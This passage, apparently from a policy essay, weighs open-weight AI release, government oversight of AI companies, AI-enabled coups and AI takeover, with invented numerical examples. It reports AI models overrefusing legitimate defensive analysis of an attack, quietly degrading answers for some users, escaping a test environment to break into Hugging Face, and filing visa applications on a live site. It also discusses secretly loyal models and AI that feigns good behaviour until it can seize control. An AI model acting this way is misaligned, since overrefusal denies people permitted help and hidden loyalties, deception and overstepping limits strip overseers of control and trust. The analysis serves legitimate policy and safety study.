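If both learn that the lag is four months rather than 12, the first will come to support openness and the second to oppose it. The lag matters to both their decisions, but measuring it more precisely wouldn't resolve their disagreement. To agree, they would have to study how much each effect changes with the lag.

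A six-month lag could also be safe one year and dangerous the next, even if open models check the leader about as well in both. Their ability to check the leader depends mainly on how they compare with it, but misuse depends on what they can do to banks, hospitals and power grids, whose defences may not improve as fast as the models do.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Releasing model weights is easier to justify if defenders gain more from a capable model than attackers do. Defenders have some advantages. A software maker can fix a flaw once and protect every customer who installs the update, and defenders can examine their own code and systems more thoroughly than outsiders can. But an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw.

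The lag gives defenders a head start. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, its earlier model with similar cyber abilities, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. If there were 10,000 vulnerabilities and software owners fixed half of the remaining ones each month, about 310 would be left after five months. If they fixed a fifth each month, nearly 3,300 would be left. The speed of repairs therefore matters at least as much as the lag, and researchers can measure it without waiting for an attack.

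An incident in July 2026 supports the signatories' claim that defenders need open models. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff first asked Anthropic's models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, which gave it valuable information about how the intrusion happened. The attack came from a closed developer's models, so keeping weights closed had not prevented it.

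Over a few days in late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source testing tool from China that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This shows that attackers use open models in serious crimes, but not how much the model contributed. To find out, investigators would need to establish whether the attacker could have done the same with older tools or a closed model.

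The House committee also warns that, even without an attacker, some of an open model's behaviour can spread when companies modify it, rename it and build it into other products. If the developer had given the model a secret loyalty, thousands of organizations might believe they controlled their own AI while a small group retained influence over all of it. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of American usage in August on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models. Uren finds the committee "a bit handwavy" about security, since any AI system could have faults that are hard to detect. Open weights at least let outsiders look for a hidden loyalty, but this helps only if their methods can find one.

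### Whether shared access would do as much

A closed developer can spread some of its power by letting many organizations use its best models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and is also testing several Chinese open models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). If enough independent bodies had access to closed models, they could find flaws and check the developers' claims without the developers releasing weights that criminals could use.

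The weakness of closed weights is that the developer can change the terms of use. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which Claude could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, which is evidence that customers have some influence today. But a developer that no longer needed their money or approval might not give way.

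Shared access could replace open weights if users had rights that the developer couldn't easily cancel. A law might require developers to give a public body a year's notice before cutting off its access, or to leave a copy of the weights with an independent custodian. A government that controlled both the developer and the custodian could still get around such a law. The case for open weights is therefore strongest where people expect courts and contracts to fail in a crisis.

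The Hugging Face incident is consistent with a policy of either open or closed weights. Anthropic could give verified defenders a version of its model with fewer restrictions, as it did with Mythos Preview. But a company under attack needs help within hours, and small or foreign organizations may struggle to prove who they are. One test would be to run mock emergencies and record how many legitimate defenders got access in time.

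### Whether comparable weights are available elsewhere

A country that restricts its own open models reduces misuse only if attackers can't download something similar from another country. This argument goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which focuses on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what people could already do. The paper proposes that analysts identify a specific threat, assess the risk and defences that would exist without open models, look for evidence of added harm, assess how easily people could defend against that harm, and state their assumptions. It found that existing research was too thin to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

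Suppose misuse of open weights carries 6 points of risk. Restricting domestic releases would add 1.5 points of risk, because fewer people could keep the leading developers in check. If nobody could get comparable weights abroad, the restriction would remove two-thirds of the misuse risk, or 4 points, which is far more than it would add. If anyone could download them from another country, it might remove only a tenth, or 0.6 points, and would do more harm than good. That would still be true if the misuse risk were 12 points, because a tenth of that is only 1.2 points.

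That verdict assumes that foreign weights are certain to remain available. In the original case, the restriction gains 2.5 points if they are unavailable and loses 0.9 if they are available, so it is the better choice if the chance that they are unavailable is above about 26%. When the misuse risk is 12 points, this threshold falls to about 4%. A legislator who thinks there is a 10% chance that foreign weights will become unavailable should reject the restriction at the lower misuse risk and adopt it at the higher one. News about misuse is irrelevant only to someone almost sure that foreign weights will remain available.

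If the US restricted American open releases, attackers could still get today's capabilities from Chinese open models. The House committee cites a US government assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open model released so far, and the strongest open models that Mozilla assessed were overwhelmingly Chinese. A ban on using Chinese models inside the US wouldn't affect attackers elsewhere, and it would be hard to apply to Americans. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what a ban would mean for an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or for a startup's improved version that somebody later hosts in Europe. The Atlantic Council would rather punish harmful conduct than ban the code.

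Newer evidence also weakens the marginal risk argument in one respect. In 2024, researchers often compared an open model with a web search, which can't build an exploit by itself. Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 adds risk even compared with closed models of similar ability, because its safeguards are much easier to bypass. The first open release of such a model therefore adds considerable risk, even if later releases add little.

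Foreign supply may not last either. China's draft rules would require an export licence for the core technology of models that meet any of several tests, including training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least two trillion parameters, or ranking in the global top 10 for certain capabilities. Akin notes that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and may allow automatic approval of open-source releases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns that companies can't yet rely on the draft exemptions. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) also describes future access as uncertain. Copies of GLM-5.3 will remain in circulation whatever China decides, but they will become less relevant as defences and closed models improve. A legislator deciding about the next generation of models could learn more from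 the final Chinese rules than from another study of today's misuse.

Developers in each country can also cite the other's models as a reason to publish their own. In the example, a country that restricts publication alone gains 0.6 points and loses 1.5, but if both countries restricted it and each gained 4 points, both would benefit. The availability of the other country's models would then be a reason to negotiate a joint restriction rather than to give up on restrictions. A joint restriction would still fail if a third country published comparable weights, and each government would need a way to tell whether the other was complying.

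### Delayed release and public models

A delay between selling a model and publishing its weights gives defenders time to prepare and still gives outsiders a copy later. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption for cooperation on security if they release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. The institute thinks this is possible but accepts that the range of suitable models may be narrow.

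How long to delay the release of a model's weights depends on how far foreign open models trail the frontier. If Chinese open models are six months behind, an American model released after a year will probably be weaker than something people can already download. Releasing it would add little danger, but also little protection against a leading developer. Its main benefit would be to give an alternative to users who worry about hidden dispositions in Chinese models. A two-month delay would check the leading developer much more, but might not give hospitals and banks enough time to fix their software. Evaluations could help by identifying dangerous models, which could then be delayed longer than the rest.

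Governments can also pay for models that no company controls. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, so even the Swiss government couldn't withdraw it. Konwinski wants a much larger research commons with frontier-scale computing, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He admits its budget wouldn't match those of the largest AI companies, but hopes independent researchers would find safety methods and designs those companies overlook. The House committees have proposed a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

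Public computing would address the objection that weights are useless without chips. But whoever allocates the computing time gains power over researchers, and access to the supercomputers isn't protected against withdrawal as the Swiss model is. A commons would spread power more reliably if several independent bodies owned the hardware and no government could exclude its critics. Public funding doesn't require open weights, so a commons could also share sensitive models only with approved researchers and publish the safer ones.

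### Restrictions in December 2026

By early December, the United States had restricted some official uses of Chinese open models but had no general limit on publishing weights. An order that became public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. A bill introduced that month, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would bar all Chinese open-weight models from government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen of two House committees want to go further and remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These measures would protect the government from models it distrusts but would do little to stop others from misusing them.

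The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It has also reportedly considered banning particular models. Other measures favour open models. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary reviews, Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Business Software Alliance cited lower costs across many industries in urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, Dille reported on December 2 in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

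Some proposals would cover American models too. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a provision that would let the government do so. The American AI Security Act would generally require developers of covered models to wait for a government review of 30 to 60 days before release. This review matters most for open weights, because a regulator can order changes to a closed model after release but can't recall published weights. For the same reason, a plan to restrict weights only after a first serious incident would come too late for the model that caused it. American courts could also limit these powers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections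 anyway.

China's licensing rules are still a draft, and the consultation on them closed on November 15. But since October 16, Chinese exporters have had to register before exporting any listed technology, which the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says includes licensing model weights to foreign users. Registration lets the government see what is leaving the country but does not itself require exporters to get permission.

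The EU doesn't ban open weights. Its AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but not for those it classes as posing systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. In October, the European Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers give developers that sell in Europe a reason to test a model before publishing it, but they have less influence on developers with no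 European business.

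## Government oversight of AI companies

Government oversight of AI companies includes the European Commission's power to inspect AI models and restrict access to them. 80,000 Hours warns that powers that help officials catch a company's leaders in a power grab could also help those officials carry out their own. An important question for oversight is therefore whether a company head or a head of state is more likely to attempt a power grab.

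### How each could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove a plotter's need for human accomplices. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could give systems a secret loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

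A company head would probably rely on secret loyalty and exclusive access. The company could train a hidden loyalty into its models and then sell them to government departments and the armed forces. If those models helped train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A head of state could act more openly. In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave the example of a leader who puts personally loyal AI systems into the military and then uses them to cancel elections.

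A company head sees new models first and decides how to train them, but has no army, and the government can arrest him or take over the company. A head of state already commands soldiers and police and can give orders that look legal, but depends on companies for the models and on officials to carry out the orders. Elected leaders have sometimes turned democracies into dictatorships, while companies have rarely taken over states. This suggests that the head of state is the greater danger, but it is weak evidence about advanced AI, because no company in the past could replace its workforce with copies of a loyal AI system.

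The answer may also change over time. A company head's advantage is probably greatest when the company's internal models are far ahead of the ones it sells. A head of state's advantage grows as AI systems replace the soldiers and civil servants who might have refused an order. The two could work together, in which case officials friendly with the company would be poor inspectors.

### The same total risk, with opposite advice

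A legislator might have to vote on a bill that would let the executive branch supervise AI companies closely. In an example with invented numbers, the bill would halve the risk of a power grab by a company and raise the risk of one by government officials by 60%.

The legislator's vote should depend on how the 6% total risk is split between companies and officials. If the risk is 4% from companies and 2% from officials, the bill changes these to 2% and 3.2%. The total falls to 5.2%, so the legislator should vote for it. If the risk is 2% from companies and 4% from officials, the bill changes these to 1% and 6.4%. The total rises to 7.4%, so the legislator should vote against it.

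Write $c$ for the risk from companies and $g$ for the risk from government officials. The bill helps if what it removes is larger than what it adds:

$$0.5c > 0.6g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{c}{g} > 1.2.$$

The break-even ratio is 1.2 to 1. Only the ratio matters, so dividing every risk by ten would not change the advice, and people who disagree tenfold about the headline probability could still agree on how to vote. People with the same headline probability could vote in opposite ways if their ratios fall on different sides of 1.2 to 1.

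A legislator who thinks the two cases equally likely should reject the bill, because the average risk is 6.3% with it and 6% without it. Learning which case is true would lower the expected risk by 0.4 percentage points, since there is an even chance of finding that the bill would lower the risk by 0.8 points. Without learning this, the legislator would have to be about 64% sure that companies are the greater danger to support the bill. The question's entropy score would still be zero, because the forecast without the bill is 6% in both cases.

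The 60% is as uncertain as anything else in the example. If the bill raised the risk from officials by only 20%, the break-even ratio would be 0.4 to 1, and the bill would reduce the total risk in both cases. It may be easier to redesign the bill than to find out who is more likely to seize power.

### Who does the overseeing

Government oversight can include powers to investigate AI companies and powers to give them orders. Inspectors who can read training records and interview staff make it harder for a company head to conceal that a model is secretly loyal to him or her. An official who can tell the company what its models must do, or punish it for refusing a request, could use that authority to obtain a model loyal to the official. If the executive branch alone holds both kinds of power, officials may be able to use them without anyone outside the branch knowing how.

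Legislatures and courts could share that information and review the orders. They would need good AI systems of their own, because people reading documents couldn't keep up with a ministry using millions of AI workers. Hadshar told Qureshi that she favours giving frontier AI to the legislature, the judiciary and investigative journalists as well as the executive. A president who controls the legislature and has appointed friendly judges would still face little resistance, so this design works best where different parties control different institutions.

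Independent auditors can check AI systems for loyalty to anyone, including the president. Their independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them and who can see their findings. A company that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one. If a minister awards auditors' licences, auditors have a reason to avoid finding evidence against that minister.

Contracts and published rules for model behaviour could limit both companies and officials. 80,000 Hours recommends designing contracts between AI companies and governments so that neither side gets too much influence. It also recommends training AI systems to follow the law, and having testers look for ways a model's written rules might let it help with a power grab. A contract for a military system might bar the company from changing the model without the ministry's knowledge, and bar the ministry from making the model obey an official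 who was breaking the law. An outside body would have to check every update, because otherwise the two sides could agree to ignore the rules.

The next table gives each design invented effects on the two risks.

| Who oversees the companies | Effect on risk from companies | Effect on risk from officials | Total if companies start at 4% and officials at 2% | Total if companies start at 2% and officials at 4% |
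|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Executive alone | Down 50% | Up 60% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Legislature and courts | Down 45% | Up 10% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Independent auditors | Down 30% | Down 10% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Contracts and rules binding both | Down 20% | Down 25% | 4.7% | 4.6% |

The last three designs reduce the total risk in both cases, so the legislator can support oversight without knowing whether companies or officials are more dangerous. But the best design is legislative and judicial oversight if companies are the greater danger, and binding rules if officials are. If the two cases are equally likely, binding rules have the lowest average risk, 4.65%. Adopting them reduces the average by 1.35 points. Learning which case is true would then reduce it by only another 0.15 points, compared with 0.4 points when the executive was the only available overseer.

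These figures assume that someone can enforce the rules against a president, which is the hardest part of the design. If binding rules had no effect on officials, the total in the second column would be 5.6%, and auditors would be the better choice there.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-page accord on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) calls it a voluntary framework. The companies promised four layers of control: technical monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

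On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They aim to have their board committees meet by that January date too. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards.

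Those standards will matter a great deal because the accord created neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring lists cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to technical systems as areas for monitoring, but not loyalty to a particular person. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls without looking for a secret loyalty.

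The accord gives officials little new authority, so it probably adds little to the risk of a power grab by the government. If it cut the risk from companies by a tenth and left the risk from officials unchanged, it would lower the total risk by only 0.4 points in one of the legislator's cases and 0.2 in the other. It would help more if auditors also searched for secret loyalties and reported their findings to someone outside the company.

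States can also require audits by law, as Illinois does. Companies can't simply withdraw from a state law as they can from the accord, and a state law doesn't depend on the president's approval. State officials don't command the US armed forces, so authority over auditors would be less useful to them in a national power grab. But Congress could override state audit laws, and the audits they require could miss a secret loyalty as easily as audits under the accord.

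### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the group answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. This arrangement is close to the design in which the executive alone oversees companies, although the force is a coordinating body, not a regulator.

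In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The force then took its first action, telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately and putting Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

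The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The force also commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers, whose topics include "model control and accountability". The force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

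Incident reports mainly help people monitor AI companies. OpenAI and other companies have sometimes disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, so there is a good case for a faster reporting system. Reports of accidental breaches are of little use for planning a coup, but officials could learn from detailed reports which models are best at breaking into computers. Sending the same reports to members of both parties on congressional committees would preserve most of the benefit and make it harder for the executive branch to keep that knowledge to itself.

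The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says prosecutors should notify the task force, when asked, if they want to open an AI-related investigation, and again before they seek charges. This coordination may prevent duplicated work and conflicting cases, but it also gives a few senior appointees early notice of any case that might embarrass an ally.

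Congress could provide a counterweight. Engadget's openly hostile article *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate what AI companies have done over the past two years. These investigations would be most relevant here if they also covered what officials asked the companies to do.

### A dispute over permitted uses

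The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case so far of a developer and a government disagreeing about who decides what a model may do. During contract talks, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) also describes temporary export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly placed on two Claude models in June.

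The Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges required only a reasonable decision, with no evidence of bad intent, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

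Both the Pentagon and Anthropic have serious arguments about power. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. A company that can veto lawful military operations has power over an elected government, and voters can't remove its chief executive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send it updates. A company planning a coup could exploit that kind of influence.

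On the other side, 17 former national security officials argued in October that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall "out of favor". They also warned that developers would stop setting safeguards if the Pentagon could penalize them for safeguards it disliked, MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. An official planning a power grab would want companies to be afraid to refuse. A promise to allow only lawful uses gives limited protection against such an official, because the official's own lawyers may decide what is lawful.

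After Anthropic challenged the appeals court's decision, Michael said on November 20 that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms prevented battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader restrictions than the two exceptions Anthropic described. Michael is also designing the system through which Anthropic and its competitors will report incidents. A company in a dispute with him might worry about how he would use its reports, which is a reason to send them to a more neutral body.

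For the legislator's crux, this is modest evidence that officials currently have more power over a single American company than the company has over them. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, so one company's refusal didn't leave it without AI. Having several suppliers checks a government only if enough of them would refuse the same improper request. But officials' power to punish a supplier doesn't show that they intend to seize the state, and it is weak evidence about what a company with much better models could do. It also doesn't show that oversight in general is harmful. The August ruling restrained the executive, and a narrower law or less deferential judges could have restrained it in September too.

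### When information does harm

Published research on who is more likely to seize power can do harm, even if it took no resources to produce, because company heads and officials may read it and act differently.

80,000 Hours lists three ways efforts to prevent AI power concentration could backfire. They could provoke opposition from people who stand to gain from concentrated power. They could give those people ideas by publicizing ways for a small group to take control. And they could start a scramble in which people who had no wish to seize power try to do so because they expect someone else to do it first.

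Accurate research could start a scramble. Suppose a credible report concludes that officials are likely to use AI to take over the country. A company head who believes it might plant a secret loyalty as a precaution. An official who learns of this would then have a reason to take over the company, even though each might have preferred to leave the other alone.

The answer was worth 0.4 points to the legislator who faced two equally likely cases and could vote only on the executive's bill. If publishing it raised the risk of a power grab by more than that, the public study would do more harm than good. A confidential briefing might give the legislator the same benefit with less danger, though those attending would have to be trustworthy.

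The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related problem in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). In his setting, people trade goods whose supply depends on something like the weather. Someone who learns the weather early can profit from trading, but only at other traders' expense, because the harvest is no bigger. Society gains nothing from the information, so whatever people spend to get it is wasted.

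Public information can even worsen everyone's prospects, as judged before anyone knows what it will reveal. Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, and neither knows which. If both dislike risk, they will agree to split the harvest evenly, so each is sure of 50 sacks. If a forecaster names the lucky farmer before they agree, that farmer has no reason to share.

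While no company head or official knows who will end up with the strongest AI, each might accept limits on everyone as insurance against losing. Once it becomes clear who will win, the winner has less reason to agree. This favors negotiating binding contracts and rules before anyone can answer the crux with confidence. It is a weaker argument against researching the crux, since the leaders will probably learn how far ahead they are even if no one publishes it.

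Hirshleifer's result applies only partly to this problem. The information he describes is worthless to society because it doesn't help anyone produce more, whereas research on power grabs can help people prevent them. An auditor who learns how to detect a secret loyalty wins business from other auditors but also makes society safer. Research can also harm society if it helps someone succeed in a power grab, since that would destroy much more than it transferred.

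Whether to publish a finding depends on who would learn something new from it. If a company's leaders already understand the weaknesses in their security, as they may, secrecy mainly keeps auditors and legislators ignorant. If a detailed attack plan is new to the leaders too, publishing it may help them more than it helps defenders. 80,000 Hours advises researchers to use less adversarial language and to favour work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency measures and audits, over detailed accounts of how an attack might proceed. For example, researchers could publish a test for secret loyalties but share the method for planting one only with the people who need it to check that the test works.

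## Weighing AI takeover against human power concentration

Until now the legislator has worried only about extreme power concentration, but merging AI projects could also change the chance of AI takeover. If merging makes one disaster less likely and the other more likely, two legislators who agree on every probability may still vote differently because they disagree about which disaster is worse.

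### The break-even weight

In another invented example, merging the AI projects cuts the risk of AI takeover from 8% to 6%, because developers race less, but raises the risk of a lasting dictatorship from 4% to 7%. The chance of either disaster rises from 12% to 13%, so a legislator who thinks they are equally bad should keep the projects separate, while one who thinks takeover is twice as bad as dictatorship should merge them.

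Write $w$ for how many times as bad takeover is as dictatorship, with each compared to a future that has neither. Merging removes 2 points of takeover risk and adds 3 points of dictatorship risk, so it is worthwhile if

$$2w > 3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > 1.5.$$

The break-even weight here is 1.5. Now suppose AI systems are much harder to control, and merging cuts the risk of takeover from 30% to 20% while still raising the risk of dictatorship from 4% to 7%. Merging is then worthwhile if $10w > 3$, meaning that dictatorship is less than about 3.3 times as bad as takeover.

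The probability of takeover affects the choice as well as the forecast, unlike question A in the original example, because merging removes a share of the takeover risk. The more likely takeover is, the more risk merging removes. If merging always removed a quarter of the takeover risk and always added 3 percentage points of dictatorship risk, someone who thought the two disasters equally bad should merge once the takeover risk passed 12%.

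The next table gives the net benefit of merging for four moral weights, in points of dictatorship risk. The last column shows how likely the 30% case would have to be for merging to be the better choice.

| How bad takeover is compared with dictatorship | Net benefit if takeover risk falls from 8% to 6% | Net benefit if it falls from 30% to 20% | Break-even chance of the 30% case |
|---|---|---|---|
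| A quarter as bad | −2.5 | −0.5 | Never merge |
| Half as bad | −2 | +2 | 50% |
| Equally bad | −1 | +7 | 12.5% |
| Twice as bad | +1 | +17 | Always merge |

Learning how hard AI is to control would not help a legislator in the top or bottom row, but it could help one in the middle two rows a lot. For example, a legislator who thinks the two disasters are equally bad and gives the 30% case a 10% chance should keep the projects apart for now. Learning which case is true would gain that legislator 0.7 points on average.

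### How hard alignment is

AI systems are misaligned when they don't reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They haven't modelled how this risk trades off against power concentration, and Forethought lists the trade-off as one way their opposition to centralizing could be wrong.

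In the example where merging removes a quarter of the takeover risk, an estimate below 10% is under the 12% threshold, so someone with that estimate who weights the two outcomes equally should keep the projects apart. A higher estimate alone wouldn't change Hadshar and Davidson's minds, because they doubt that a merger would reduce takeover risk much. If a merger increased that risk, a higher estimate would strengthen the case against merging.

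Few people can rule out either case in the example. In a 2023 review of the evidence, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes, Hadshar found it hard to justify near-certainty on either side. Misaligned AI systems that seek power might be a large existential risk, or no such risk at all.

OpenAI's incidents of July and September 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, are evidence that alignment is not yet reliable. They are much weaker evidence about takeover, because a system can overstep its limits to finish a task without seeking power for itself.

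Developers also publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A good result is weak evidence, because a system able to take over might behave well in tests whatever its goals were. Suppose a model passes 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 85% of the time if it is hard, and the legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is hard. A pass lowers that chance to 28%, while a failure raises it to 56%. If the legislator thinks takeover is half as bad as dictatorship, the chance that alignment is hard must reach 50% to justify merging, so only a failure would change the legislator's vote. A decision to withhold a model because it failed such tests would therefore be more informative than a favourable system card. The number of failures also depends on how thoroughly developers test, so a rise from one year to the next might only reflect better testing.

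Alignment difficulty also affects the risk of dictatorship. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a misaligned AGI might take control from humans, but an aligned one would serve whoever controlled it, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power. Progress on alignment could therefore replace some takeover risk with dictatorship risk. Conversely, 80,000 Hours suggests that people who want power may hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them. If hard alignment halved the dictatorship risk that merging adds, from 3 points to 1.5, merging would be worthwhile in the 30% case unless dictatorship were more than 6.7 times as bad as takeover.

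### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, counts a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's or by a group of humans, including Anthropic's own staff, using AI to seize power illegitimately. The passage, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), doesn't rank the two.

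Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He first compares how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. He thinks current systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

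However, the comparison should be between the kinds of people and AI systems that would seize power, because the average person and the average AI system would not. A person who seized power would be more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and lacking in empathy, which psychologists call the dark triad traits. Such a person might be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is much less likely for an AI.

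Selection for bad values among those who seize power could count more heavily against AI than against humans. Davidson expects AI values to be better than human values on average but much less predictable. If only those with very bad values seized power, the AIs that did so might be worse than the humans because AI values vary more. He replies that a takeover would mainly show a lack of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI could lack corrigibility and still have fairly good values. A powerful AI would also make fewer disastrous blunders, though a human ruler could take its advice.

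Davidson's main doubt is that developers may soon train AI systems mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward productivity and not kindness. A system trained this way might use the future for something nearly worthless to people. He suggests training software agents in simulated companies with colleagues and customers, where someone occasionally checks how the agents treat both.

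Several readers of the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He answered that difficulty affects the chance of an AI takeover, whereas he was writing about how bad one would be. One reader countered that it affects both, because the methods that failed to prevent a takeover probably also failed to give the AI good values. Alignment difficulty therefore matters more to the choice of strategy than the table suggests. Learning that alignment is hard should raise both the estimated risk of AI takeover and the weight placed on it, and in the example both changes favour merging.

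People also dispute whether an AI's kind behaviour is evidence of good goals. One commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would be as nice as possible until it had a chance to take over, so its behaviour in training wouldn't show whether its goals were good or bad. Another pointed out that systems trained by trial and error often learn a goal their developers didn't intend. For example, an image classifier meant to identify tumours might learn to identify the rulers in the photographs. Davidson is confident that AI systems will care about things people recognize, but if they don't, a misaligned system would have no particular reason to keep anyone alive.

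One commenter argued that extinction seems more likely under AI takeover because human rulers usually want something from other people, even if only fear or admiration. A critic replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler like Hitler might kill more than 95% of humanity if he had loyal AI for labor and company. The first commenter still thought the outcomes very different, because survivors might one day recover their freedom. The strength of that argument depends on how permanent the dictatorship is, and 80,000 Hours warns that AI could preserve a ruler's values long after the ruler's death.

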